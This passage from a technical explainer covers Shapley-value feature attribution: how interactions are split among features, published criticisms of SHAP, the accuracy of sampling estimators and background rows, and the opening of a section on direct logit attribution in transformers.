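$$1.25 + \tfrac12(0.25) = 1.375 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.25 + \tfrac12(0.25) = 0.375.$$

These are the same shares that came from averaging over four baselines.

When features are correlated, the interventional, conditional and purified decompositions are all different. For the background in which 80% of rows match, the results at (1,1) are:

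| Decomposition | $x_1$ alone | $x_2$ alone | Pair | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the interventional function | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Implied by the conditional function | 1.4 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Purified by Hooker's rule | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The constant is 1.4 in each row. The first and third rows give the same shares here because the two features take the value 1 equally often, but in general the two rows' shares differ.

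The pair term is negative in the conditional row, although the model adds a positive product, because the redundant interaction that correlation creates outweighs the product's own interaction, which Enouen and Liu call synergistic. A Shapley value adds fractions of both kinds of interaction, so a reader can't tell how much of each it contains.

Conversely, Bordt and von Luxburg prove that every way of writing a model as a sum has a matching value function, in which $v(S)$ is the total of the terms whose features are all in $S$. Giving each feature in an EBM its own listed term plus half of each of its pair terms therefore produces exact Shapley values, but for a value function that drops any term with an absent feature. These equal the usual interventional values if the features are independent and the terms are purified for the same background, but may differ without purification. In the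 example, the listed terms of 2, 0 and 1 give shares of 2.5 and 0.5, which match the baseline (0,0) but not the uniform background, where the shares are 1.375 and 0.375.

### What the split hides

Different functions can have the same Shapley values at an input. With the baseline (0,0), both $2x_1 + x_1x_2$ and the additive model $2.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ have shares of 2.5 and 0.5 at (1,1). We therefore can't tell from one row whether a share comes from a feature's own effect or from interactions. Comparing more rows can help because the shares add up to the prediction, so two models must have different shares on any row where their predictions differ. At (1,0), for example, the share of $x_1$ is 2 in the first model and 2.5 in the second.

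Interactions of opposite sign can also cancel. In the model $x_1x_2 - x_1x_3$, with all features equal to 1 and an all-zero baseline, $x_1$ receives half of 1 and half of −1, so its share is zero. Yet if $x_3$ were 0, changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 would raise the output by 1. A main effect can cancel against an interaction in the same way. In $x_1 - 2x_1x_2$ at (1,1), the share of $x_1$ is $1 - 1 = 0$, although setting $x_1$ to 0 would raise the output from −1 to 0.

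Some people read a zero share as "no effect". *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. The conclusion may be true, but the Shapley values alone don't establish it.

A feature's share can rise while the prediction falls. For example, suppose the model is $3x_1 - 4x_1x_2$ and the baseline is all zeros. In rows with $x_2 = 1$, the prediction is $3x_1 - 4x_1 = -x_1$, so it falls as $x_1$ grows. But $x_1$ receives only half of the pair term, so its share is $3x_1 - 2x_1 = x_1$, which rises. The other half goes to $x_2$, whose share, $-2x_1$, falls even though $x_2$ hasn't changed. A dependence plot for $x_1$ would therefore slope upwards in these rows, opposite to the prediction. This reversal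 happens whenever the interaction's slope opposes the main effect's and is between one and two times as steep. It may explain the heart-disease example, where age's share rose with age but the patient's predicted risk fell.

Interactions large enough to matter are common. In a bicycle hire dataset, for example, the effect of the hour depends strongly on whether it is a workday. Enouen and Liu report a normalized error of 17.4% for an additive model without interactions, 6.6% for a neural network and 6.2% for an additive model with some interactions. The network's SHAP values show the workday pattern, but mixed with the effects of other features. In the additive model with interactions, readers can inspect the term for hour and workday directly.

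A model that relies more on interactions isn't necessarily more accurate. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average number of features per implied term in four kinds of model on four datasets. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training rows, relied heavily on interactions but tended to be less accurate than an additive model without interactions.

### Indices that keep interactions separate

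An analyst can avoid some of the splitting by reporting numbers for pairs or larger groups as well as for single features. With three such interaction indices, the numbers still add up to the prediction minus its reference value. Each index has a maximum group size, and they differ in how they treat interactions above that size.

- **n-Shapley values**, from Bordt and von Luxburg, start from an index that Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined in 1999, whose numbers don't add up to the prediction. They keep that index for groups of the maximum size and correct the smaller groups until the total is right.
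- **Shapley-Taylor** leaves the implied terms of all smaller groups untouched and divides each larger interaction equally among the groups of the maximum size that it contains.
- **Faith-SHAP** chooses the numbers that best reproduce the value function over all coalitions, by a weighted least-squares fit. With single features only, the same fit gives ordinary Shapley values.

Suppose a model has one interaction term worth 1 and the analyst allows only single features and pairs. The coefficients that Enouen and Liu tabulate give these results.

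| Index | Three-way term: each feature | Three-way term: each pair | Four-way term: each feature | Four-way term: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Faith-SHAP | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/5 | 3/10 |

Each row adds up to 1 for either term. A four-way term contains four features and six pairs, so n-Shapley gives −1 to the features in total and 2 to the pairs. These offsetting amounts grow with the number of features in the interaction. For a ten-way term, the pairs get 5 and the features −4 under n-Shapley, and about 2.45 and −1.45 under Faith-SHAP. A negative number for a single feature may therefore be a correction for a large interaction rather than a negative effect of the feature itself. With Shapley-Taylor, the single-feature numbers are always the implied terms, and only the pair numbers are mixtures.

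If no interaction involves more features than the maximum, no interaction needs to be divided. By the recovery theorem, all three indices then equal the terms implied by the value function, provided that the value function is interventional or the features are independent. In the running example with the uniform background, a maximum of two features is enough, and all three indices return 1.25, 0.25 and 0.25. An EBM's listed terms may still differ from the implied terms until the analyst purifies them.

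Separate terms are also harder to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with a checkerboard function, which alternates between 0 and 1 across the cells of a grid with $k$ dimensions. Knowing fewer than $k$ coordinates does not help predict a cell's value, so the function consists of a single $k$-way interaction. They estimated terms of every order up to ten, using between 100 and 1,000,000 samples to approximate the value function, and repeated this on five random datasets.

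With small samples, the estimates showed lower-order effects that did not exist. For the three-way checkerboard, these false effects disappeared as the samples grew, and the estimate became precise. For the seven-way checkerboard, the experiment reliably detected the interaction but could not measure it precisely with any reasonable number of samples.

The formula for $m_S$ combines 8 values of the value function for a three-way term and 128 for a seven-way term. If each value is off by at most 0.01, the three-way term can be off by up to 0.08 and the seven-way term by up to 1.28. An ordinary Shapley value is an average of differences between two values, so it can be off by at most 0.02. Adding the terms into one share per feature loses information but makes the result more stable.

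### Do interactions explain the failures of Shapley values?

Several papers describe cases where Shapley values mislead even when computed exactly. Enouen and Liu argue that critics have not identified a common cause of these failures, and propose interactions as that cause. They prove that SHAP is faithful only to models without any interactions, even redundant ones. They also prove the converse, that SHAP can answer every question about such models if the analyst can see how the shares change as each feature varies. If interactions caused all the failures, an analyst could rule out such failures by checking for interactions.

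The reply works well against Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. One of their classifiers outputs $x_2$ if $x_1$ is 1, and $x_3$ if $x_1$ is 0. At (1,0,1) the output is 0, and the values $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ guarantee it. No other minimal set does, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. At (1,1,1) all three features are relevant, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ together guarantee the output and so do $x_2$ and $x_3$. With all inputs equally likely, the Shapley values are:

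| Input | Output | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Share of $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,1) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.375 | 0.125 |
| (1,1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

The equal split explains why an irrelevant feature has a non-zero share in the first row and a relevant feature has a share of zero in the second. At (1,0,1), the implied terms are 0.25 for $x_3$ alone and −0.25 for $x_3$ with $x_1$. They cancel because the model's output does not depend on $x_3$ when $x_1$ is 1. But half of the pair term goes to $x_1$, which leaves $x_3$ with 0.125. At (1,1,1), $x_1$ has two pair terms, 0.25 and −0.25, and its halves of them cancel.

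Counterexamples of this kind always need an interaction. An additive model in which two features each have an effect has at least three possible outputs, but these classifiers output only 0 or 1. An additive classifier with these outputs can therefore use only one feature, which gets all the credit and is the only relevant one. The shares in the table correctly report average effects over coalitions, some of which leave $x_1$ unknown, but they don't reliably show which features were needed for the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva propose a score that does reflect relevance, although it requires listing all the minimal sets, which is difficult for complex models.

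*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that explanations that give each feature one number can fail even for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It also proves that scoring groups of features can avoid this failure.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns how a model behaves near an input, such as whether raising a feature would raise the prediction, so it does not apply here. It covers any attribution method, including interventional SHAP, whose shares add up to the prediction minus the background average and which explains each feature's function separately when the model is additive. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, then for any test based on the shares, the worst-case rates of correct answers for the two possible behaviours add up to at most 1, which is no better than random guessing.

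The proof uses purely additive models, in which a feature's share is $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$. Changing $f_j$ only far from the input changes the average, and hence the share, but leaves the function near the input the same. A function that rises near the input can therefore have the same share as one that falls there.

The problem can occur even in a model with one feature. One example is $f(x) = x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with a background whose mean is 0 and whose mean square is 0.6. The prediction is 0 and the background average is 0.6, so the share is −0.6. But the slope at 1 is $2 - 1 = 1$, so a small increase in the feature raises the prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues considered models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and proved that under similar conditions the sign of the share gives the wrong direction more than a quarter of the time.

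Enouen and Liu partly concede the point. They write that these tests change one feature at a time and so cannot reveal the limitation caused by interactions. In their view, the tests rely on a misreading of SHAP, which gives the height of a curve at one point, not its slope. An analyst who wants the slope should compute the share at several values of the feature. That works for $x^2 - x$, where the share is always the prediction minus 0.6. It fails for $3x_1 - 4x_1x_2$, where the share rises as the prediction falls. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and recomputing the prediction, which is simpler and works in both cases.

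Their experiments suggest that the problem matters in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and tested whether attribution methods could identify which direction of change would raise the prediction and whether the prediction was sensitive to a feature. SHAP was close to random guessing. On simple tabular data, methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, such as the gradient, could do better, but on images every method was close to random. These networks contain both interactions and curved effects, so the experiments can't show which caused more of the errors.

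A further criticism concerns suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model by cancelling noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, in both their interventional and conditional forms, among the methods that give such variables credit. For example, let $x_1$ be a signal plus noise and $x_2$ the noise alone, with signal and noise independent and both standard normal. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal perfectly. At (1,1) the signal is 0 and the results are:

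| Value function | $x_1$ alone | $x_2$ alone | Pair | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

With the conditional function, all the credit for $x_2$ comes from its half of the pair interaction term. The interventional function has no such term, so the share of $x_2$ is its model term. That share correctly reflects the model, which subtracts $x_2$, and it misleads only someone who takes it as evidence that $x_2$ is associated with the outcome.

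The choice of value function causes other difficulties that don't depend on interactions. Even for the additive model $3x_1 + 2x_2$, the background decided which feature had the larger share. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) separate the counterexamples about relevance from earlier criticism, including *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, because the earlier work concerned practical tools that only approximate Shapley values. This understates the scope of the earlier paper, since its objection to having to choose between interventional and conditional values applies equally to exact Shapley values. Enouen and Liu's accuracy check can reveal interactions that the model needs, but passing it doesn't show that the analyst chose a suitable background or that a share gives the direction of a feature's effect.

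## Estimating Shapley values and measuring the error

An exact calculation with $n$ features evaluates $2^n$ coalitions, because each feature is either present or absent. With a background of 100 rows, each coalition takes 100 model runs, so explaining one prediction takes about 100,000 runs for 10 features, 100 million for 20 and 100 billion for 30.

### Models that escape the doubling

Linear models and tree ensembles have fast exact methods, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* adds Gaussian processes and graph neural networks to the list. These methods can greatly reduce computation. For example, in *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) used interventional TreeSHAP to compute exact values for a model with 1,024 features.

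Anyone comparing an EBM's terms with its Shapley values can also avoid sampling. By linearity, a feature's interventional Shapley value on the scale of the sum is the total of its Shapley values for the individual terms, and by the dummy axiom each term is divided only among the features in it. A pair term has four coalitions, so an EBM with 20 features and 18 pair terms needs only 20 averages and 18 small calculations.

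Such a shortcut may not work on every output scale. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that computing exact Shapley values for logistic regression is #P-hard, even with independent features. This is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a large class of puzzles, which nobody knows how to do quickly. The link function causes the difficulty, since logistic regression is a linear model on the log-odds scale.

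### Sampling orders of joining

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value directly:

1. Shuffle the features into a random order.
2. Evaluate the value function with no features present.
3. Add the features one at a time in that order, and credit each with the change in value when it joins.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each feature's changes.

Each order takes about $n$ evaluations of the value function. In the running example, $2x_1 + x_1x_2$ at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), adding $x_1$ changes the value by either 2 or 3, depending on the order, so an estimate from a single order is always 0.5 away from the exact value of 2.5. The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the exact value, is the standard deviation of these changes divided by the square root of the number of orders. For $x_1$ it is $0.5/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.16$ with ten orders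 and 0.05 with a hundred. Each further decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many orders.

In an additive model, where every order gives the same result, one complete order is enough.

### Fitting a regression to coalitions

Kernel SHAP samples coalitions rather than orders. It looks for one number per feature such that the numbers of a coalition's members add up to roughly that coalition's value:

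$$v(S) \approx v(\emptyset) + \sum_{j \in S} \phi_j.$$

In general no set of numbers fits every coalition, so the method minimizes the squared misfit, weighted by

$$w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

and requires an exact fit for the empty and full coalitions. If the regression includes all the coalitions, its solution is the Shapley values. In practice, the program draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to these weights, evaluates them, and solves an ordinary least-squares problem on the draws.

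The running example has only two coalitions to fit, and they have equal weights. The coalition of $x_1$ alone is worth 2, and the coalition of $x_2$ alone is worth 0. The values 2 and 0 would fit both, but their sum is 1 short of the required total of 3. Least squares splits the shortfall equally and returns 2.5 and 0.5. If the program had sampled only the first coalition, it would have returned 2 and 1, which fit that coalition exactly but are each wrong by 0.5.

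For an additive value function, the regression is exact once the sampled coalitions determine every coefficient, a condition known as full rank. With $n$ features and a fixed total, this can take as few as $n-1$ distinct coalitions.

### Pairing a coalition with its complement

Many programs reduce the error by evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. In permutation sampling, the equivalent is to run each feature order forwards and then backwards. In the running example, one such pair gives the exact Shapley values, 2.5 and 0.5.

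*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* explains why this works. Any value function is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \tfrac12\big[v(S) - v(N\setminus S)\big], \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \tfrac12\big[v(S) + v(N\setminus S)\big].$$

The even part has no effect on the Shapley values. If adding feature $i$ to $S$ raises the even part by $d$, then adding $i$ to the features left out, $N \setminus (S \cup \{i\})$, lowers it by $d$, because the coalitions before and after this second step are the complements of the first two, in reverse order. The Shapley formula gives both changes the same weight, so they cancel. The values of a coalition and its complement determine the odd part exactly, so sampling them in pairs removes the noise that the even part would otherwise add to the estimate.

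It also removes the sampling error from pair interactions. For example, if a value function is 1 when features 1 and 2 are both present and 0 otherwise, its odd part is −½ with neither feature, 0 with one and ½ with both. The odd part is additive because adding either feature always raises it by ½. A three-way interaction doesn't simplify this way. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with a zero baseline, the order 1, 2, 3 and its reverse give average shares of ½, 0 and ½, while the exact shares are ⅓ each.

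Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that paired sampling gives exact Shapley values when the value function has no interactions among three or more features. In that case, permutation sampling needs only one order and its reverse, and Kernel SHAP needs $n-1$ linearly independent coalitions and their complements. The result for permutations was already in the SHAP library's manual, but Mayer and Wüthrich could find no proof of it. To test for interactions among three or more features, one can run two different orders, each both ways, on the same background. If the two orders give different shares, the value function must contain such an interaction.

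Beyond that case, pairing isn't guaranteed to help. Mayer and Wüthrich also proved that pairing never increases Kernel SHAP's error in large samples, but they compared n pairs with n single coalitions, which require half as many evaluations. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* warns that pairing can do worse because it halves the number of independent draws, but in that paper's tests with 10,000 evaluations, paired sampling did better on every dataset.

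### Separable features and correct totals

For both methods, Mayer and Wüthrich proved that in large samples the estimates are approximately normally distributed around the exact values, with a spread inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. A program can therefore calculate standard errors from a single run. In an example with four features, the predicted standard errors closely matched the actual spread over 1,000 repetitions, even at the smallest sample size of 256. But four features have only 14 coalitions to sample, so this match is weak evidence that the standard errors are accurate when the sample covers a tiny fraction of the coalitions.

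Their five-feature example shows a difference between the methods. The value function is the sum of a part for features 1 and 2, which has at most a pairwise interaction, and a part for features 3, 4 and 5, which has a three-way interaction.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | −0.8153 | −0.1830 | −1.1116 | 0.5998 | 0.7837 |
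| One order and its reverse | −0.8153 | −0.1830 | −1.5522 | 1.4810 | 0.3431 |

Permutation sampling recovers the values for features 1 and 2 exactly because the part of the model for the other three features is the same before and after either one is added, so it cancels in the difference. Kernel SHAP fits all five values at once, so error in fitting the three-way interaction also affects the estimates for features outside it. With 100 sampled pairs, it gave −0.8593 for feature 1. If a model is additive in some features and has complex interactions among the rest, permutation sampling will reproduce the additive features' centred terms, while Kernel SHAP may only approximate them.

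That error is avoidable, since five features have only 15 pairs of coalitions to evaluate. Drawing 100 pairs with replacement repeats some pairs more often than their weights justify. In *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, Aanes (2026) compares drawing with replacement to collecting coupons, where the last few take longest to find, and samples without replacement instead. This method performed about as well as the shapr package's current method, which draws with replacement but weights each coalition by its expected frequency rather than its actual frequency.

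Permutation sampling is not always the better choice. In an example with ten features, it had a smaller error than Kernel SHAP for the same number of samples, but each of its paired samples took 20 evaluations, compared with two for Kernel SHAP. For the same number of evaluations, Kernel SHAP was more accurate.

The five estimates in the second row of the table add up to −0.7264, as do the exact values, but feature 4's estimated share is more than twice its exact value, which moves the feature from fourth place to second. Permutation sampling always gives the correct total because the intermediate values along each order cancel, leaving $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Kernel SHAP also gives the correct total, even from a single sampled coalition, because the regression requires it. A correct total from such a method is therefore no evidence that the individual shares are accurate. Checking the total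 is useful for a list of model terms, where nothing forces the sum and a wrong total means that something is missing.

### Better estimators and their errors

Kernel SHAP's sampling weights favour very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, it draws a single feature about 20% of the time and a set of five about 7% of the time. Leverage SHAP, which Christopher Musco and Teal Witter introduced in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), samples coalitions by their leverage scores, which measure how much one data point can influence a regression. A coalition $S$ has score $1/\binom{n}{|S|}$, so every size from 1 to $n-1$ has the same total probability, about 11% each with ten features. The regression then weights each draw by $w(S)$ divided by the probability of drawing it, as *RelShap* (2026) sets out, so the method still estimates the Shapley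 values.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that a sample of order $n\log^2 n$ is enough for the usual large-sample error formula to apply to Leverage SHAP, compared with $n\log^4 n$ for Kernel SHAP. Both sizes are sufficient but involve unknown constants, so an analyst can't use them to decide how many coalitions to sample.

More recent methods fit a flexible model to the sampled coalition values and compute that model's Shapley values exactly:

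- Regression MSR, from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), fits boosted trees and then corrects for what the trees missed.
- *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to Kernel SHAP's regression, which becomes slow when there are many of them.
- OddSHAP, from *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, uses trees to find the largest odd interactions and fits only those.
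- ShapleyOG models the odd part with a Gaussian process, which also estimates its own uncertainty, and uses that uncertainty to choose which pair of coalitions to evaluate next.

Rundel and colleagues compared all of these approaches except PolySHAP on 15 explanation tasks with known exact values. The table shows results for four of the tasks at a budget of 1,024 coalitions. Each figure is the geometric mean, over 30 predictions, of the length of the error vector as a percentage of the length of the vector of exact shares.

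| Estimator | Income (14 features) | Forest fires (13) | Bankruptcy (64) | Crime (101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 4.2% | 44% | 16% | 13% |
| Kernel SHAP, unpaired | 3.2% | 14% | 32% | 18% |
| Leverage SHAP | 1.4% | 13% | 5.3% | 6.2% |
| Regression MSR | 1.3% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| OddSHAP | 0.7% | 14% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| ShapleyOG | 0.4% | 14% | 2.2% | 2.7% |

Kernel SHAP ran without pairing, so the gap between it and Leverage SHAP reflects more than the choice of coalition sizes. An overall error of 5% can be larger than a minor feature's entire share. In the forest-fire task, even the best method was off by 13% after evaluating an eighth of the 8,192 coalitions. Evaluating all of them would take eight times as long and give the exact values.

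ShapleyOG matched OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the evaluations, but it takes time to choose coalitions. OddSHAP therefore reaches a given accuracy sooner when one evaluation takes a hundredth of a second, while ShapleyOG is faster when one takes a tenth of a second or more. *ShaplEIG* (2026), the predecessor of ShapleyOG, also chose coalitions adaptively, but in the same tests it needed up to 23 hours for 2,048 evaluations.

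Regression MSR, the tree-based method, is the least predictable. *PolySHAP* reports that it does very well except where trees approximate the value function poorly, as in the crime data. *Verified SHAP* (2026), which computes exact values for neural networks on datasets where that was previously infeasible, also found Regression MSR's accuracy volatile. It confirmed that Leverage SHAP beats Kernel SHAP. An estimator that assumes too much about the model can also fail on some models. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* tested a design that treats all interactions of five or more features as zero. With about 100 evaluations per feature, the design's mean squared error was about a seventh of OddSHAP's on a tree model of cancer data, but about 35 times OddSHAP's on a neural network that classifies film reviews.

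### Error from the background rows

All these figures measure the error from sampling coalitions, with the value function held fixed. Using 100 background rows in place of the full training data adds a separate error that evaluating more coalitions can't reduce, because those rows define a slightly different value function.

An additive model shows this error on its own. Once one order is complete or the regression has full rank, the error from sampling coalitions is zero, and the share of feature $j$ is

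$$\hat\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K f_j(x_j^{(k)}),$$

where $x_j^{(k)}$ is the feature's value in background row $k$. Only the average varies from sample to sample, and its standard error is about $\text{sd}(f_j)/\sqrt{K}$. If the term has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the background has 100 rows, the standard error is 0.15. Halving it takes 400 rows.

This error shifts the feature's share by the same amount in every prediction explained with that background. The difference between two applicants' income shares is therefore exact. But income and debt have different shifts, so if an applicant's income share is 1.0 and debt share is 0.9, their order may depend on which rows were sampled.

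When the model has interactions, the shift also varies between predictions. For the product $x_1x_2$, the interventional share of $x_1$ includes half of $x_1$ times the background mean of $x_2$. If the sampled mean of $x_2$ is 0.1 too high, this term is 0.05 too high when $x_1 = 1$ and unaffected when $x_1 = 0$.

An analyst can quickly check the shares for error by comparing the base value, which is the average prediction over the background, with the average prediction over all the training rows. This takes only one run of the model per row. In an additive model, the errors in the shares sum to the error in the base value with its sign reversed, so a large gap means that some shares are wrong. A close match is weaker evidence that the shares are accurate, because errors in different features can cancel.

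### How often the top features change

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured what these errors do to the rankings that people read. They used four datasets and five kinds of model, from single decision trees to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables. They kept each trained model fixed and explained every test case five times, with a new background of 100 rows each time. Five runs make ten pairs to compare. The results for the FT-Transformer, with Kernel SHAP and randomly chosen rows, were:

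| Dataset | Features | Top feature not the same in all five runs | Top feature differs between two runs | Top-three set differs between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 8.1% | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 11.4% | 5.9% | 30% |
| ACS Income | 8 | not reported | not reported | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 67.7% | 42.9% | 49% |

The researchers do not attribute all of this disagreement to the background, because the seed they set did not fully control Kernel SHAP's choice of coalitions. Their design still separates the two errors fairly well. In the three datasets with at most ten features, the budget covered every coalition, so the disagreement must come from the background. When all five runs used the full training background for Diabetes, the disagreement rounded to zero. German Credit has 65,536 coalitions, and the budget was 1,024. With the full background,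 the top-three sets for the neural models still differed in about 9–13% of comparisons, which only the sampling of coalitions can explain.

Larger backgrounds made explanations more stable, but the improvement was slow. For Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced changes in the top three features from 49% to 19%. An algorithm that selects more representative rows reduced changes in the top feature from 42.9% to 32.0%. Some confident predictions still had unstable explanations.

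The shares themselves changed little between runs. Almost no pair of runs exceeded the study's threshold for notable disagreement, measured by the distance between their lists of shares. The rankings changed mainly because many features had nearly equal shares, which a ranked chart still puts in order. This makes the instability less alarming for someone who reads the values, but not for a rejected applicant who receives a list of three reasons.

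On the two smaller datasets, retraining the model with a new seed usually changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did, but on the two larger ones it usually changed them less. Conditional Shapley values, tested on the Diabetes dataset, also varied, though the top feature changed somewhat less often than with interventional values. On a dataset of heart-rhythm records with 278 features, Kernel SHAP kept only ten features per explanation to simplify the regression, and the top feature varied across the five runs in more than half of the cases.

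### Why k-means backgrounds are stable but less accurate

Some analysts shrink a large background with k-means clustering, which groups similar rows and represents each group by its centre. Hwang and colleagues found that backgrounds of 100 centres gave nearly the same explanation on every run. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, those explanations were about three to eight times farther from the full-background values than explanations from random rows. For the decision tree, the top three features differed from the full-background top three in 89% of comparisons with k-means and 6% with random rows. Some of the neural models' outputs differed between the runs being compared, which makes their distances less reliable, but the tree models were unaffected.

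The clustering finds similar centres each time, so every run repeats the same error and rerunning can't reveal it. Suppose a model contains the term $x^2$ and a cluster holds two rows, with $x = 0$ and $x = 2$. The term averages 2 over the rows but equals 1 at the centre, $x = 1$. Random rows give different answers each time, but those answers are right on average. For a linear term, the average over centres is correct when weighted by cluster size, apart from any rounding of the centres. In Hwang and colleagues' setup, Kernel SHAP used these weights but Permutation SHAP did not.

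### A procedure for repeated runs

For a single prediction, repetition is usually affordable. Explaining 9,000 Give Me Some Credit cases took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per case. The following steps use that time to measure the error:

1. Settle the value function, the output scale and the background that the shares are meant to describe, such as all the training rows.
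2. Use an exact method if the model has one. With up to about 13 features, consider evaluating every coalition.
3. Otherwise, run the explanation at least five times, with new background rows and new coalitions each time. Run one seed twice as well, to check that the seed controls what it should.
4. For each feature, calculate the mean and standard deviation over the runs. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs.
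5. Repeat the runs with the background fixed. If most of the variation disappears, add background rows. If it remains, add coalitions.
6. Double the budget until the leading features keep their order in every run, or until the standard errors are smaller than any difference that would matter.

The last condition is necessary because the ranking of features with equal shares will never stabilize. The earlier runs can still be used. Interventional shares are averages over the background, so averaging five runs, each with a separate random background of 100 rows, gives the same background error as one run with 500 rows.

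To decide whether one feature ranks above another, we can calculate the difference between their shares within each run, because errors in the same run are related. Suppose the differences in five runs are 0.10, −0.02, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.00. Their mean is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.027. With five runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean, from about −0.03 to 0.13. Because this interval includes zero, the features should be reported as tied.

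One German Credit applicant in Hwang and colleagues' study shows what such a report can look like. The model gave a 94% probability of bad credit risk, and the five runs produced these shares:

| Feature | Median share | Range | Ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings status | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account status | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
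| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

No feature ranked in the top three in four or more runs, so these runs don't support naming any three features as the main reasons. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same data, three features ranked in the top three at least four times.

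The bootstrap is a common way to estimate standard errors from a single run. It recalculates the shares from random resamples of the evaluated coalitions. Aanes points out that the ordinary bootstrap can give a nonzero standard error even after the program has evaluated every coalition and no uncertainty from sampling coalitions remains. Aanes proposes a version that accounts for the finite number of coalitions. A standard error based only on resampling coalitions does not include the error from the background.

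Running a second estimator on the same background is another useful check. In tests on models of relational databases, Levi-Yosefi and colleagues found that permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP often gave very similar importance scores. Agreement suggests that the error from sampling coalitions is small, but both estimators would share any error from a poor background.

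## Exact sums inside neural networks and language models

The exact terms described so far came from models designed to be additive. The output of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, is also a sum, although transformers were not designed for that purpose. Each term comes from a part of the network instead of an input feature, and removing one part often changes what the others add.

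### A logit as a sum over components

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score called a logit for every token that could come next. It first turns each input token into a list of numbers, the token's embedding. Each layer then applies several attention heads, which copy information between positions, and an MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time. These components don't overwrite the numbers they receive. Each one adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. At the last position, the final total is

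$$r = e + \sum_{h} a_h + \sum_{\ell} m_\ell,$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$. The model divides $r$ by a scale $\sigma$, a step called normalisation, and multiplies the result by fixed weights $w_t$ to get the logit of token $t$:

$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{w_t \cdot r}{\sigma} + b_t = \frac{w_t \cdot e}{\sigma} + \sum_h \frac{w_t \cdot a_h}{\sigma} + \sum_\ell \frac{w_t \cdot m_\ell}{\sigma} + b_t.$$

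Each fraction on the right is one component's direct contribution, and listing these contributions is called direct logit attribution. The scale $\sigma$ depends on the size of $r$, and therefore on every component. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) makes the sum linear by holding $\sigma$ at its value from the actual run. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the paper also sets a zero point by subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary.

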